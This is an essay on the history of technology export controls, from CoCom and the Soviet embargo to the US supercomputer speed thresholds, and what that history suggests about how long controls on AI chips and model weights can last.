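# Do access controls outlast fast AI progress? What the history of technology proliferation shows

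## What is an access control, and when has it become obsolete?

An access control is any rule or measure that determines who may obtain or use a technology. Governments impose many of them through export licences, secrecy laws and limits on sales. A developer also imposes one when it sells its strongest software only to customers it has vetted, whether or not the law requires it. The usual aim is to stop or slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability.

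Such controls are old, and so are attempts to get round them. Eighteenth-century Britain banned the export of its textile machinery, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, worked to evade the ban. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes this episode and dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress authorised the president to control exports of military equipment. Congress passed a comprehensive peacetime law in 1949, the same year the United States and its allies began their joint embargo on the Soviet bloc. American rules can still apply to a US-made item when a foreign buyer resells it, so they also bind firms in many other countries.

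### The working parts of an export control

An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. The hard cases are mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a warhead.

US export control starts from the Commerce Control List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry has a classification number, a description of the item and the reason for controlling it. Fergusson and colleagues explain that BIS can also refuse a licence for an unlisted product if the buyer intends a military use or has a part in weapons proliferation.

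Many entries also contain a technical threshold, a number that divides the items that need a licence from those that do not. In the US computer rules of 1996, the threshold depended on the destination and the buyer. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a study by the audit office of Congress, describes what each tier could buy. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. In tier 3, which included Russia and China, civilian buyers needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS, but military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction needed one from 2,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 countries, which the US government classed as terrorist, could get practically nothing. An exporter could therefore sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a bank in Beijing without a licence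 but needed one to sell it to a missile institute there, so the rule depended on the exporter knowing who was buying.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS. Within nine days the Commerce Department must grant or refuse the application, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. Disputes go up through a series of interagency committees, which have 90 days in all, and can reach the president. Licences may carry conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for selling certain AI chips to China under a January 2026 policy, including customer screening, physical security at the buyer's site and third-party testing before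 the chips leave the United States. An individual who breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years for each criminal violation.

Exporters must do much of the end-user check themselves, finding out who will use the item and for what. For example, under a US rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres, an exporter faces a red flag if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, and must resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter reading of the same provision, in which the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.

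BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. Under the University of Pittsburgh's guidance, a foreign student may operate controlled equipment in an American laboratory without a licence, but her professor may need one before giving her the technology or source code behind it. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications, only 4% of all licence applications. About 44% of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals.

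### Foreign availability and the obsolete control

A licence requirement achieves little if the target can get the same thing elsewhere. American law calls this condition foreign availability, and since 1969 Congress has directed the government to consider it when deciding what to control. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four criteria:

- The item is available in fact: the target country makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
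- It comes from a non-US source.
- Its quality is comparable in function, performance, service life and any other attribute that led to the control.
- There is enough of it to defeat the control. For a country such as China or Russia, that means enough to meet its military needs.

An exporter can submit catalogues, photographs or eyewitness depositions as evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the item meets all four criteria, the normal result is decontrol, the removal of the licence requirement. The president may keep the control for national-security reasons, but must negotiate with the supplier governments to cut off the other source. The procedure covers only national-security controls, so a foreign-policy control can remain in place after a finding that the item is available.

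When GAO applied the test to fast computers in 1998, it found little foreign competition and concluded that countries such as China could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. The Commerce Department objected to the test as a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in permeable global markets. GAO replied that the concept was still in the law, and that Commerce had told Congress that March to set control levels above foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helps to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

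Commerce's complaint has some merit. The legal test requires a foreign supplier, but controls on an item can fail without one because so many people own it. Under a wider definition that covers both cases, a control is obsolete when its targets can get the capability anyway, or when its dividing line no longer separates sensitive items from ordinary ones.

How soon a control becomes obsolete depends heavily on other producers. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls states that controls on widely available items are generally less effective when one country applies them alone. The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels go further in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), arguing that controls work only if all producers comply. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf accepts that a country must sometimes act alone, but argues from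 history and economics that controls imposed this way eventually stop working. Advocates of control therefore look for a chokepoint, a hard-to-replace input that few suppliers make.

### What there is to control in AI

An AI model such as a chatbot is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and the total is the model's training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to AI and argues that computing power is the easiest to govern. Chips are physical objects, few firms can make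 the advanced ones, and a seller can withhold them. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which people can copy and share.

A government or developer can step in at three points: the chips, the weights and the use of a running model.

Chip controls apply before a model exists. Their weakness is that a customer in one country can use a chip in another. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. But the rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment, but WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly gives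 BIS the authority to do so.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. A US rule of January 2025 required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to a summary on JD Supra. It exempted open-weight models and also, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for needing a licence would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger open model, rather like an availability test that needs no application.

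Control over use applies to closed models. The model runs on the developer's computers and users receive only its answers, so the developer can check who is asking, refuse some requests, close accounts and tighten these limits at any time. By contrast, a chip stays with its buyer once sold, and nobody can recall a copied set of weights. Regulators sometimes use controls on chips to restrict weights as well. For example, under the January 2026 policy on chips for China, a firm that rents out the chips must ensure that weights trained on them do not reach users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

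### Denial and delay

An access control can deny a capability, so that the target never gets it, or delay it, so that the target gets it later or at a higher cost. In most disputes about whether a control "works", the answer depends on whether "works" means denial or delay.

Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the Cold War embargo by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, and Soviet submarines gained quiet propellers that made them harder to track. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which recounts the affair, describes the embargo's aim as denying cutting-edge military technology to the Warsaw Pact. By that standard, the embargo clearly failed in this case. If the aim was only to delay the Soviets, the embargo might still have been worth having, depending on how long they had gone without such machinery.

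Officials have often wanted access controls to delay rivals. Krige and Daniels find that as early as the 1970s, the main goal of the American system was to keep rivals at least one technological generation behind. By that standard, the policy was still working if a rival obtained the previous generation's machine but couldn't get the current one.

Arguments about chips for China divide in the same way. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants to deny China the technologies behind advanced military AI (FDD 2025). *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the controls as attempts to "limit or delay" and finds mixed results. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, an analyst named Sanders calls the controls effective even with present levels of smuggling, because they impose a large extra cost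 on Chinese AI development. Smuggling disproves a claim of complete denial but not Sanders's claim. Supporting that claim requires evidence of how much more Chinese developers pay and what they go without as a result.

### Four ways in which a control ends

A control can become obsolete when ordinary products exceed its threshold. Suppose a government requires a licence for heat-sensing cameras above 300,000 pixels when only armies buy them. Nine years later, carmakers fit 600,000-pixel sensors to family cars so that drivers can see deer at night. Nobody has broken the rule and no rival has built its own camera, yet officials must either license millions of cars or abandon the limit. A Stanford study that GAO summarised in a 1998 companion report came to a similar conclusion about computers, that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much to enforce, become increasingly ineffective and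 damage the credibility of export controls in general.

A control can become obsolete when its target builds or buys a substitute. Suppose a country stops selling its rival a bearing that no other country makes. After six years the rival's state laboratory produces one that wears out in half the time, and a year later a firm in a third country offers a better one. Whether the control lasted six years or seven depends on how good a substitute has to be to count.

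The item can leak. Suppose a trading company orders forty controlled lathes for a fictitious bicycle factory and ships them to the embargoed country. That country now has the lathes but no regular supply of spare parts, and the rule still stops honest sellers. A leak of information defeats the control more completely, because whoever steals one copy of a design file or a model's weights can make as many more as they need.

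The government can withdraw the control. Suppose ministers ban exports of a satellite lens, and five years later a new government that wants the sales lifts the ban. If the target still has no lens of its own, the control was still working when it ended. A control may also end before it has had any effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the four-month-old rule that contained the control on model weights, and it removed that control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Governments also withdraw controls partially. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for conditional sales to China of the H200, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia.

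The date of repeal is therefore poor evidence of when a control stopped working. A government may repeal a control that still works, or it may keep one long after the target has found another source, as the president's override allows.

### The lag, and the counterfactual

The simplest way to measure how long a control lasts is to count the time until the target obtains the capability. The count can start when the capability first appears, which gives the lag between the first holder and the target, or when the control begins, which gives the life of the control. If a machine first runs in 2000, a government restricts access to it from 2004, and the rival has one in 2010, the lag is ten years and the control lasted six.

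Even the end date can be uncertain. When GAO examined domestically built computers in 1998, China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine that US officials had not confirmed, and India had refused to let US officials test its own. Building a prototype is also far short of producing machines in quantity.

Neither figure measures the delay that the control caused, because that depends on the date on which the target would have had the capability without the control, which nobody can observe. If that date was 2008 in the example, the control delayed the rival by two of the six years. The six years are still useful as an upper limit, because a control can hardly delay anything before it begins. The delay could also have been zero, since the rival might have needed until 2010 anyway for lack of money, engineers or interest.

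Other cases are less helpful because judging them requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses China's rise in solar power and electric cars but does not claim that export controls would have prevented it. It argues that much depends on the state of the world market, the complexity of the technology and how advanced the target already is. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* can judge the effect of the October 2022 chip controls on Chinese chipmaking only against an estimate of what would have happened without them.

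A control may also speed up one capability while delaying another. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that uncertainty about American supplies made Chinese firms speed up work on their own chips, and notes that executives of Huawei, the main beneficiary, acknowledge US policy's role. FDD holds that China's drive for self-reliance predates the chip controls and is not a response to them. Both can be right, since the controls may have sped up a drive that was already under way. Huawei's executives know what moved their firm, but they also have an interest in persuading Washington that its controls backfire. Whether the controls delayed China also depends on the capability being measured, since they kept Chinese developers from buying more good chips sooner but may lead China to learn to make good chips sooner.

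## How long did the Cold War embargo hold back the Soviet bloc?

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc ran from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, call it the longest single case study of high-technology export controls between rival powers. Member governments ran it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met regularly in Paris. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen.

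CoCom had no treaty behind it. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, describes a gentlemen's agreement, kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. The members negotiated common lists of banned goods, including computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could block a change to the lists or another member's request for an exception. Each government enforced the lists on its own exporters, but only the United States also controlled what foreign buyers did with the goods afterwards.

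A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The United States asked for many of them, and other members followed its example. The Nixon administration, for example, let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet ballistic missiles.

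China faced a harsher, separate embargo, run by a related body called ChinCom that the allies set up after China entered the Korean War. Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom's purpose as long-term competition with another superpower, and ChinCom's as punishment for what American officials called Chinese aggression in Korea. American officials did not regard China as a technological competitor in the 1950s.

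### How far behind the Soviets were

Western analysts usually measured the Soviet lag by comparing when American factories began producing something with when Soviet factories made, or were expected to make, the equivalent. For example, a CIA memorandum from before 1975 forecast that if the Soviets could buy modern equipment and know-how abroad, they might by 1975 build a computer fit for economic data processing, copied from one that the Americans had mastered producing in 1964. The New York Times' *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (1988) reports that American factories had produced 32-bit microprocessors since 1984. Soviet designers visiting the United States in the summer of 1988 said that they were only designing prototypes and that mass production was two years away.

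Other estimates came from intelligence agencies. CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* reproduces a US intelligence estimate, numbered for 1983, of which year's Western technology the Soviets could then put into future weapons. CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) gives the intelligence community's range for computer hardware. The estimate for microelectronics in the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) drew on stolen Soviet documents.

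| Period | What the estimate covers | Soviet lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 (forecast) | Computer for economic data processing | 11, from the dates given | CIA |
| Mid-1970s (judged in 1985) | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 | US Department of Defense |
| About 1983 | Technology ready for future weapons | About 5, but up to 15 in some areas of computing | CIA |
| 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 | US Department of Defense |
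| 1985 | Computer hardware | 4 to 10 | CIA |
| 1988 | Mass production of 32-bit microprocessors | 6, from the dates given | The New York Times |

The estimates differ partly because a country can be close behind in one kind of chip and far behind in the largest computers. But officials also disagreed about the same field. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In 1985 the department put the mid-1970s lead in microelectronics at more than twice that. The later figure was based on better evidence, because by then the department had the Soviets' own files. It also appeared in a paper written to warn contractors and allied governments about theft, and a steep fall in the lead made the warning stronger. Together, the estimates suggest that the gap in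 chips was about a decade in the mid-1970s and about five or six years in the 1980s, with a wider gap in some kinds of computer.

### The Farewell documents

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, began working for French intelligence, which code-named him "Farewell". He photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. According to Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, a few American officials had suspected such an effort, but nobody had documented it. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source that summer. Lind and Mastanduno date Directorate T, the KGB branch at the centre of the effort, to 1963, while Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, dates it to 1970.

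The Defense Department used the Farewell material in its 1985 paper. Robert Gates of the CIA sent copies to a think-tank director and a Senate aide on the day the paper was released, and hinted that his agency had prepared it (Gates 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). The paper describes two Soviet programmes.

In one Soviet programme, weapons designers in twelve industries requested equipment and documents, the Military Industrial Commission (which oversaw Soviet weapons production) approved the requests, and the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies went to find the items. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests, bringing back over 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve military systems. They copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor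 so closely that they kept the equivalent part number.

The other programme bought machinery in bulk for Soviet production lines, through dummy firms, false licences and hired middlemen. In one year in the early 1970s it illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, which are used in making chips. By the early 1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment. The US Department of Defense attributed the advances in Soviet microelectronics, which had cut the Western lead from 10–12 years to 4–6 years, largely to this equipment.

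The clearest military gain came from documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that these documents saved them about five years and 35 million roubles in developing a radar that lets a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it. For weapons research in general, the paper reports savings of up to two years on advanced projects and up to five on early ones.

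These savings may be overstated, because the figures came from Soviet managers, who tended to inflate them to enhance their own role. The American analysts nevertheless judged the totals conservative. The paper in Gates's mailing concludes that the time the Soviets took to field advanced weapons stayed about the same. On that evidence, stolen technology improved the weapons and freed resources for other projects, but did not bring new weapons into service much sooner.

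The documents also contain some evidence that the controls worked. Soviet agencies met only about a third of the requests each year, which American analysts took as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and industrial security had some effect. But a request could fail for many other reasons, and the Soviets kept looking for the items they had not found.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

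In the early 1980s, Toshiba supplied the milling machines that gave Soviet submarines quieter propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied their computer controls. Galeev and Sastry report that the suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. The export papers concealed what the goods were. Norway's trade ministry listed the controls as spares for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on the CoCom lists.

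Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment, also against the rules. The French government later defended those sales, claiming that the machines were only slightly above the CoCom limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO sensors could not track submarines with these propellers. The United States imposed sanctions on Kongsberg and banned imports of Toshiba products. Galeev and Sastry consider this the only evasion case that drew a strong American response, and attribute the response partly to American anxiety about competition from Japan.

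The sale may have mattered less than the scandal implied. The Soviets were already working on quieter submarines with other Western equipment. The paper that Gates circulated in 1985, two years before the affair became public, lists an acoustic spectrum analyser that Soviet military intelligence had obtained for submarine quieting, and narrow-band analysers acquired for the same purpose in the late 1970s. If French firms were selling comparable milling machines, the Soviets might have bought from them if Toshiba had refused. A submarine's noise also depends on much more than its propeller. The sale probably helped, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the other equipment.

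### Embargo, central planning and copying

Soviet computing would have lagged even without an embargo. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the lag to factories that put production quotas ahead of quality, managers who gained little by risking a new technology, and design institutes that worked apart from the plants, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the factory. It also mentions officials' fear that people might use computers against the regime.

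Imports did not solve these problems. Galeev and Sastry describe how a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to buy the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. The economist Philip Hanson, whose work Lind and Mastanduno draw on, found that Soviet chemical plants remained dependent on their Western suppliers. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

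Copying added its own delay. An engineer who copies a chip has to wait for the original to appear, obtain one, work out how it functions and then equip a factory to make it. By then, the original's makers have moved on to a newer chip. The historian Chris Miller argues that this strategy condemned Soviet chipmaking to backwardness. The American analysts of 1985 expected copying to become even harder, because an engineer would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each chip.

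Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, conclude that internal failures explain most of the gap. They report that even studies designed to find an effect of export controls found no substantial evidence of one. They also point out that the gap did not close between 1969, when the United States relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them again. If the embargo had been the main obstacle, a decade of easier trade should have made more difference.

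That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the relaxation left out the most important equipment. According to the pre-1975 CIA memorandum, CoCom and American controls had so far denied the Soviets the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits. By one account, the Soviets were weakest in that same technology. Carl Hammer, a computer scientist at the American firm Sperry Univac who often visited Soviet installations, told Time that the Soviets were nearly equal to the Americans in designing and building computers and lagged because they had not mastered chips.

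The best evidence that the embargo caused some of the delay is that the gap in microelectronics fell by about six years in a decade once the Soviets had obtained thousands of chip-making machines. If the machines were largely responsible, as the Defense Department believed, then lacking them had set the Soviets back several years. Six years is best treated as an upper limit, since the Soviets were also building new chip factories and would have made some progress without stolen equipment. Hanson concludes that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, because it helped to delay it. A delay of a few years in chips would be consistent with his judgement and Mountain's estimate. Central planning and copying would still be the larger causes of the gap, which was once a decade wide.

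### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, which they offer as a warning about current American controls on China. The first is that lists of controlled goods grow, and that a longer list is harder to enforce and encourages allies to defect. They give several reasons for this growth. Civilian technology feeds military power, so officials find it hard to separate the two. The Defense Department's 1976 Bucy report proposed controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and the department later compiled a list covering fifteen broad areas of technology. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct that had nothing to do with the goods, such as the trial of a dissident. And members of Congress publicised embarrassing cases, such as the use of trucks from a Western-equipped Soviet factory to carry troops into Afghanistan,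 so officials learned to control too much rather than too little. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

Their second lesson is that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway, and that its own economy held it back more than the embargo did. The third is that enforcement divided the allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, even though the allies shared a military enemy and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact.

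Galeev and Sastry are more favourable, writing that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they also call its results mixed. They attribute the success it did have to the cooperation of the main producing countries, and note that CoCom was already in place when transistors began to transform telecommunications in the 1950s.

The history of chip-making equipment supports parts of both accounts. American firms began selling integrated circuits in the early 1960s, and the embargo denied the Soviets the technology to mass-produce them for roughly a decade. By the early 1970s the Soviets were smuggling in furnaces by the dozen, so the embargo had failed as an attempt at denial about twenty years before it ended. It looks more successful as an attempt to keep the Soviets a generation behind, since in 1988 their engineers were still designing prototypes of a chip that Americans could buy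 inside a computer costing less than $2,000. CoCom's members wanted this lag, though Soviet planners were responsible for much of it.

The first lesson fits this history only in part. Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list after an earlier one that included even typewriters. Leakage grew during the 1970s, when Washington was relaxing controls and members were winning thousands of exceptions, and much of it came before the expansion that followed the Bucy report. Soviet espionage and allied exceptions therefore explain the first wave of leaks better than an overlong list does. The lesson fits the 1980s better, when the controls covered goods on open sale. For example, the Soviets had bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before the West restricted it around 1980, and they kept getting it through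 smugglers afterwards, according to the US Department of Defense.

The Soviet Union lagged in chips, but American analysts in 1985 rated its technology for tanks, artillery and anti-tank missiles as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. Lind and Mastanduno stress that it remained a serious military threat to NATO for four decades. The embargo could delay a capability by years without changing the military balance by much.

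### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. By the early 1990s American businesses and allied governments were calling for looser controls, and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Two years later they and other states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 participating countries include Russia, other former members of the Soviet bloc, India and South Africa, but not China.

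Wassenaar keeps a common list of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which its members later extended to some hacking tools. But it names no target country, and each government decides whether to license a sale. Members must report certain sales and refusals to one another, but a government that could have vetoed another's exceptional sale under CoCom may now only learn of it from a report. Levin and colleagues add that no member can make the others follow its refusals, and that the members have agreed on no penalty for breaking the rules.

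Russia's membership has further weakened the arrangement. As relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. The United States has therefore pursued its controls on China either alone or through agreements with a few allies. The extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips are on the Wassenaar list, but the listing does not oblige any member to withhold them from China or anyone else.

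## Why did the limits on computer exports have to be raised again and again?

The United States kept its own limits on exports of fast computers after CoCom ended. Each limit was a speed above which an exporter needed a licence, and the government raised the limits repeatedly between 1994 and 2002. They are the closest precedent for the computing thresholds that governments now set for AI, because officials had to use a single number to separate sensitive machines from ordinary ones while the ordinary machines got faster every year.

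The limits had a military purpose. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists weapons design, battlefield management and the simulation of nuclear explosions among the uses of fast computers. Simulation lets a country that has already tested nuclear weapons run fewer further tests and hide its progress, but it helps a country without test data much less, because the simulations depend on that data.

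### From a list of machines to a number

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to a communist country. Personal computers made that impractical because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first wave of them. This history comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford study that the government later relied on when it set its limits.

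Only Japanese firms competed with American ones in the fastest machines. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control exports of about ten supercomputers, listed by name. Manufacturers complained that licensing decisions were arbitrary, and in 1991 the governments replaced the list with a definition based on speed, which counted any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. Foreign buyers of these machines might have to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded the computer's activity.

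Within two years, some desktop workstations were fast enough to count as supercomputers under the export rules. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the firm's workstations now exceeded it. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the lobbying that year. A Sun Microsystems executive said that American workstation makers were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean firms outside CoCom. The American Electronics Association compared a mid-range workstation to "a Lego set" because a buyer could turn it into a supercomputer by swapping in a board with faster processors.

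In September 1993 the administration proposed raising the definition from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would go no higher than 1,500, and the United States adopted that figure in February 1994. Johnston treats 2,000 as the level adopted in 1993, but GAO and Goodman and colleagues both give 1,500 as the level before 1996.

### The limits from 1996 to 2002

Under the four-tier system of January 1996, the government kept raising the limits for tiers 2 and 3. Tier 2 included South America, South-East Asia and several former Eastern bloc states, and tier 3 included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speeds, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

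| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 30,000 or 33,000 (the report gives both) | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Merged with tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (in force from March) | Merged with tier 1 | 190,000 |

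Two other thresholds were separate from these licence limits. One was the definition of a supercomputer, which determined the safeguards. The other was a notification level that Congress added in a law of November 1997. Under that law, an exporter had to tell the Commerce Department before sending a tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even if the sale needed no licence. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The law also required officials to visit each of these computers after delivery.

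Congress acted after reports that American computers had reached weapons laboratories. The US government had refused several times to license computers for Russian nuclear work, but a Russian laboratory that designs nuclear weapons obtained 16 IBM machines (GAO counts 17). An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Chinese military institute had also acquired a Sun computer through a Hong Kong distributor. That computer was returned to the United States in 1997.

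The new law made the limits slower to change. The president could raise the notification level only after justifying the increase to Congress and waiting six months. In February 2000 he announced an increase to 12,500 MTOPS. It took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later he announced that 28,000 would replace it.

### How fast the limit doubled

I measure how quickly the licence limits rose from the tier 3 limits, which are comparable with one another. This excludes the figures from 1991 to 1994, which defined a supercomputer, and the figure of 2,000, which was only a proposal. For civilian buyers, the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002, doubling about every 15 months. For military buyers, it rose 95-fold over the same period, doubling about every 11 months, but part of that increase came from the decision in 2000 to stop treating military buyers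 separately.

By Moore's law, an industry rule of thumb, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The civilian limit rose considerably faster, mainly because manufacturers were also putting more processors into an ordinary machine. Officials set the August 2000 limit just above the speed of an eight-processor computer, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, that they expected to be widely available within months. The 2002 limit was reportedly based on a popular 32-processor server rated at 190,000 MTOPS. The server was about seven times as fast as the earlier computer with four times as many processors, so speed per processor rose less than twofold.

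The increases were also unevenly spaced. The government announced none between January 1996 and July 1999, and then five in thirty months. Computers kept getting faster during the pause, and for much of that time exporters worked under a limit that the study behind it had expected to be outdated by 1997.

### The Stanford test

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned Goodman and colleagues to find out whether a sensible limit still existed. Their test compares two speeds. The lower is the speed of the fastest computer that the target countries can get despite the controls, by making it themselves or by buying a Western machine that nobody can track. The upper is the minimum speed needed for the least demanding of the important military tasks that such a computer cannot perform. A sensible limit lies between the two, because a lower one would burden exporters without keeping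 anything from the target countries, and a higher one would let those countries buy a computer fast enough for at least one of those tasks.

The study considered the size, age, price, numbers in use, sales channels and ease of upgrading of Western machines to decide which were uncontrollable. For example, buyers had installed several thousand Silicon Graphics Challenge machines, many of them sold through dealers, so the maker did not control where each one went. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add processors without the maker's help. The study assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after the first deliveries, when a second-hand market had developed.

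By this method, the lower speed in mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks required at least about 7,000, and a group of battlefield tasks, including defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. This left room for a limit, and the government set the civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000.

The gap between the lowest speed that export controls could effectively restrict and the speeds needed for important tasks was already closing. The lowest controllable speed rises as commercial computers improve, while the speed needed for a particular task tends to fall as programmers find more efficient methods. Once the lowest controllable speed exceeds what a task needs, export controls can no longer keep the computing for that task from anyone. For example, American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By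 1995, a limit low enough to deny that machine to a rival would also have covered workstations on general sale. Officials can then raise the limit to protect the next most demanding task, but a limit is worth having only if some important task still needs more than the lowest controllable speed.

Goodman and colleagues expected the lower speed to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, above the first group of tasks, and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, above the start of the second. They suspected that most military uses of fast computers were already possible on machines whose export could not be controlled, or would be by the end of the decade. They advised the government to repeat the analysis at least once a year, but it left the 7,000 limit unchanged for three and a half years.

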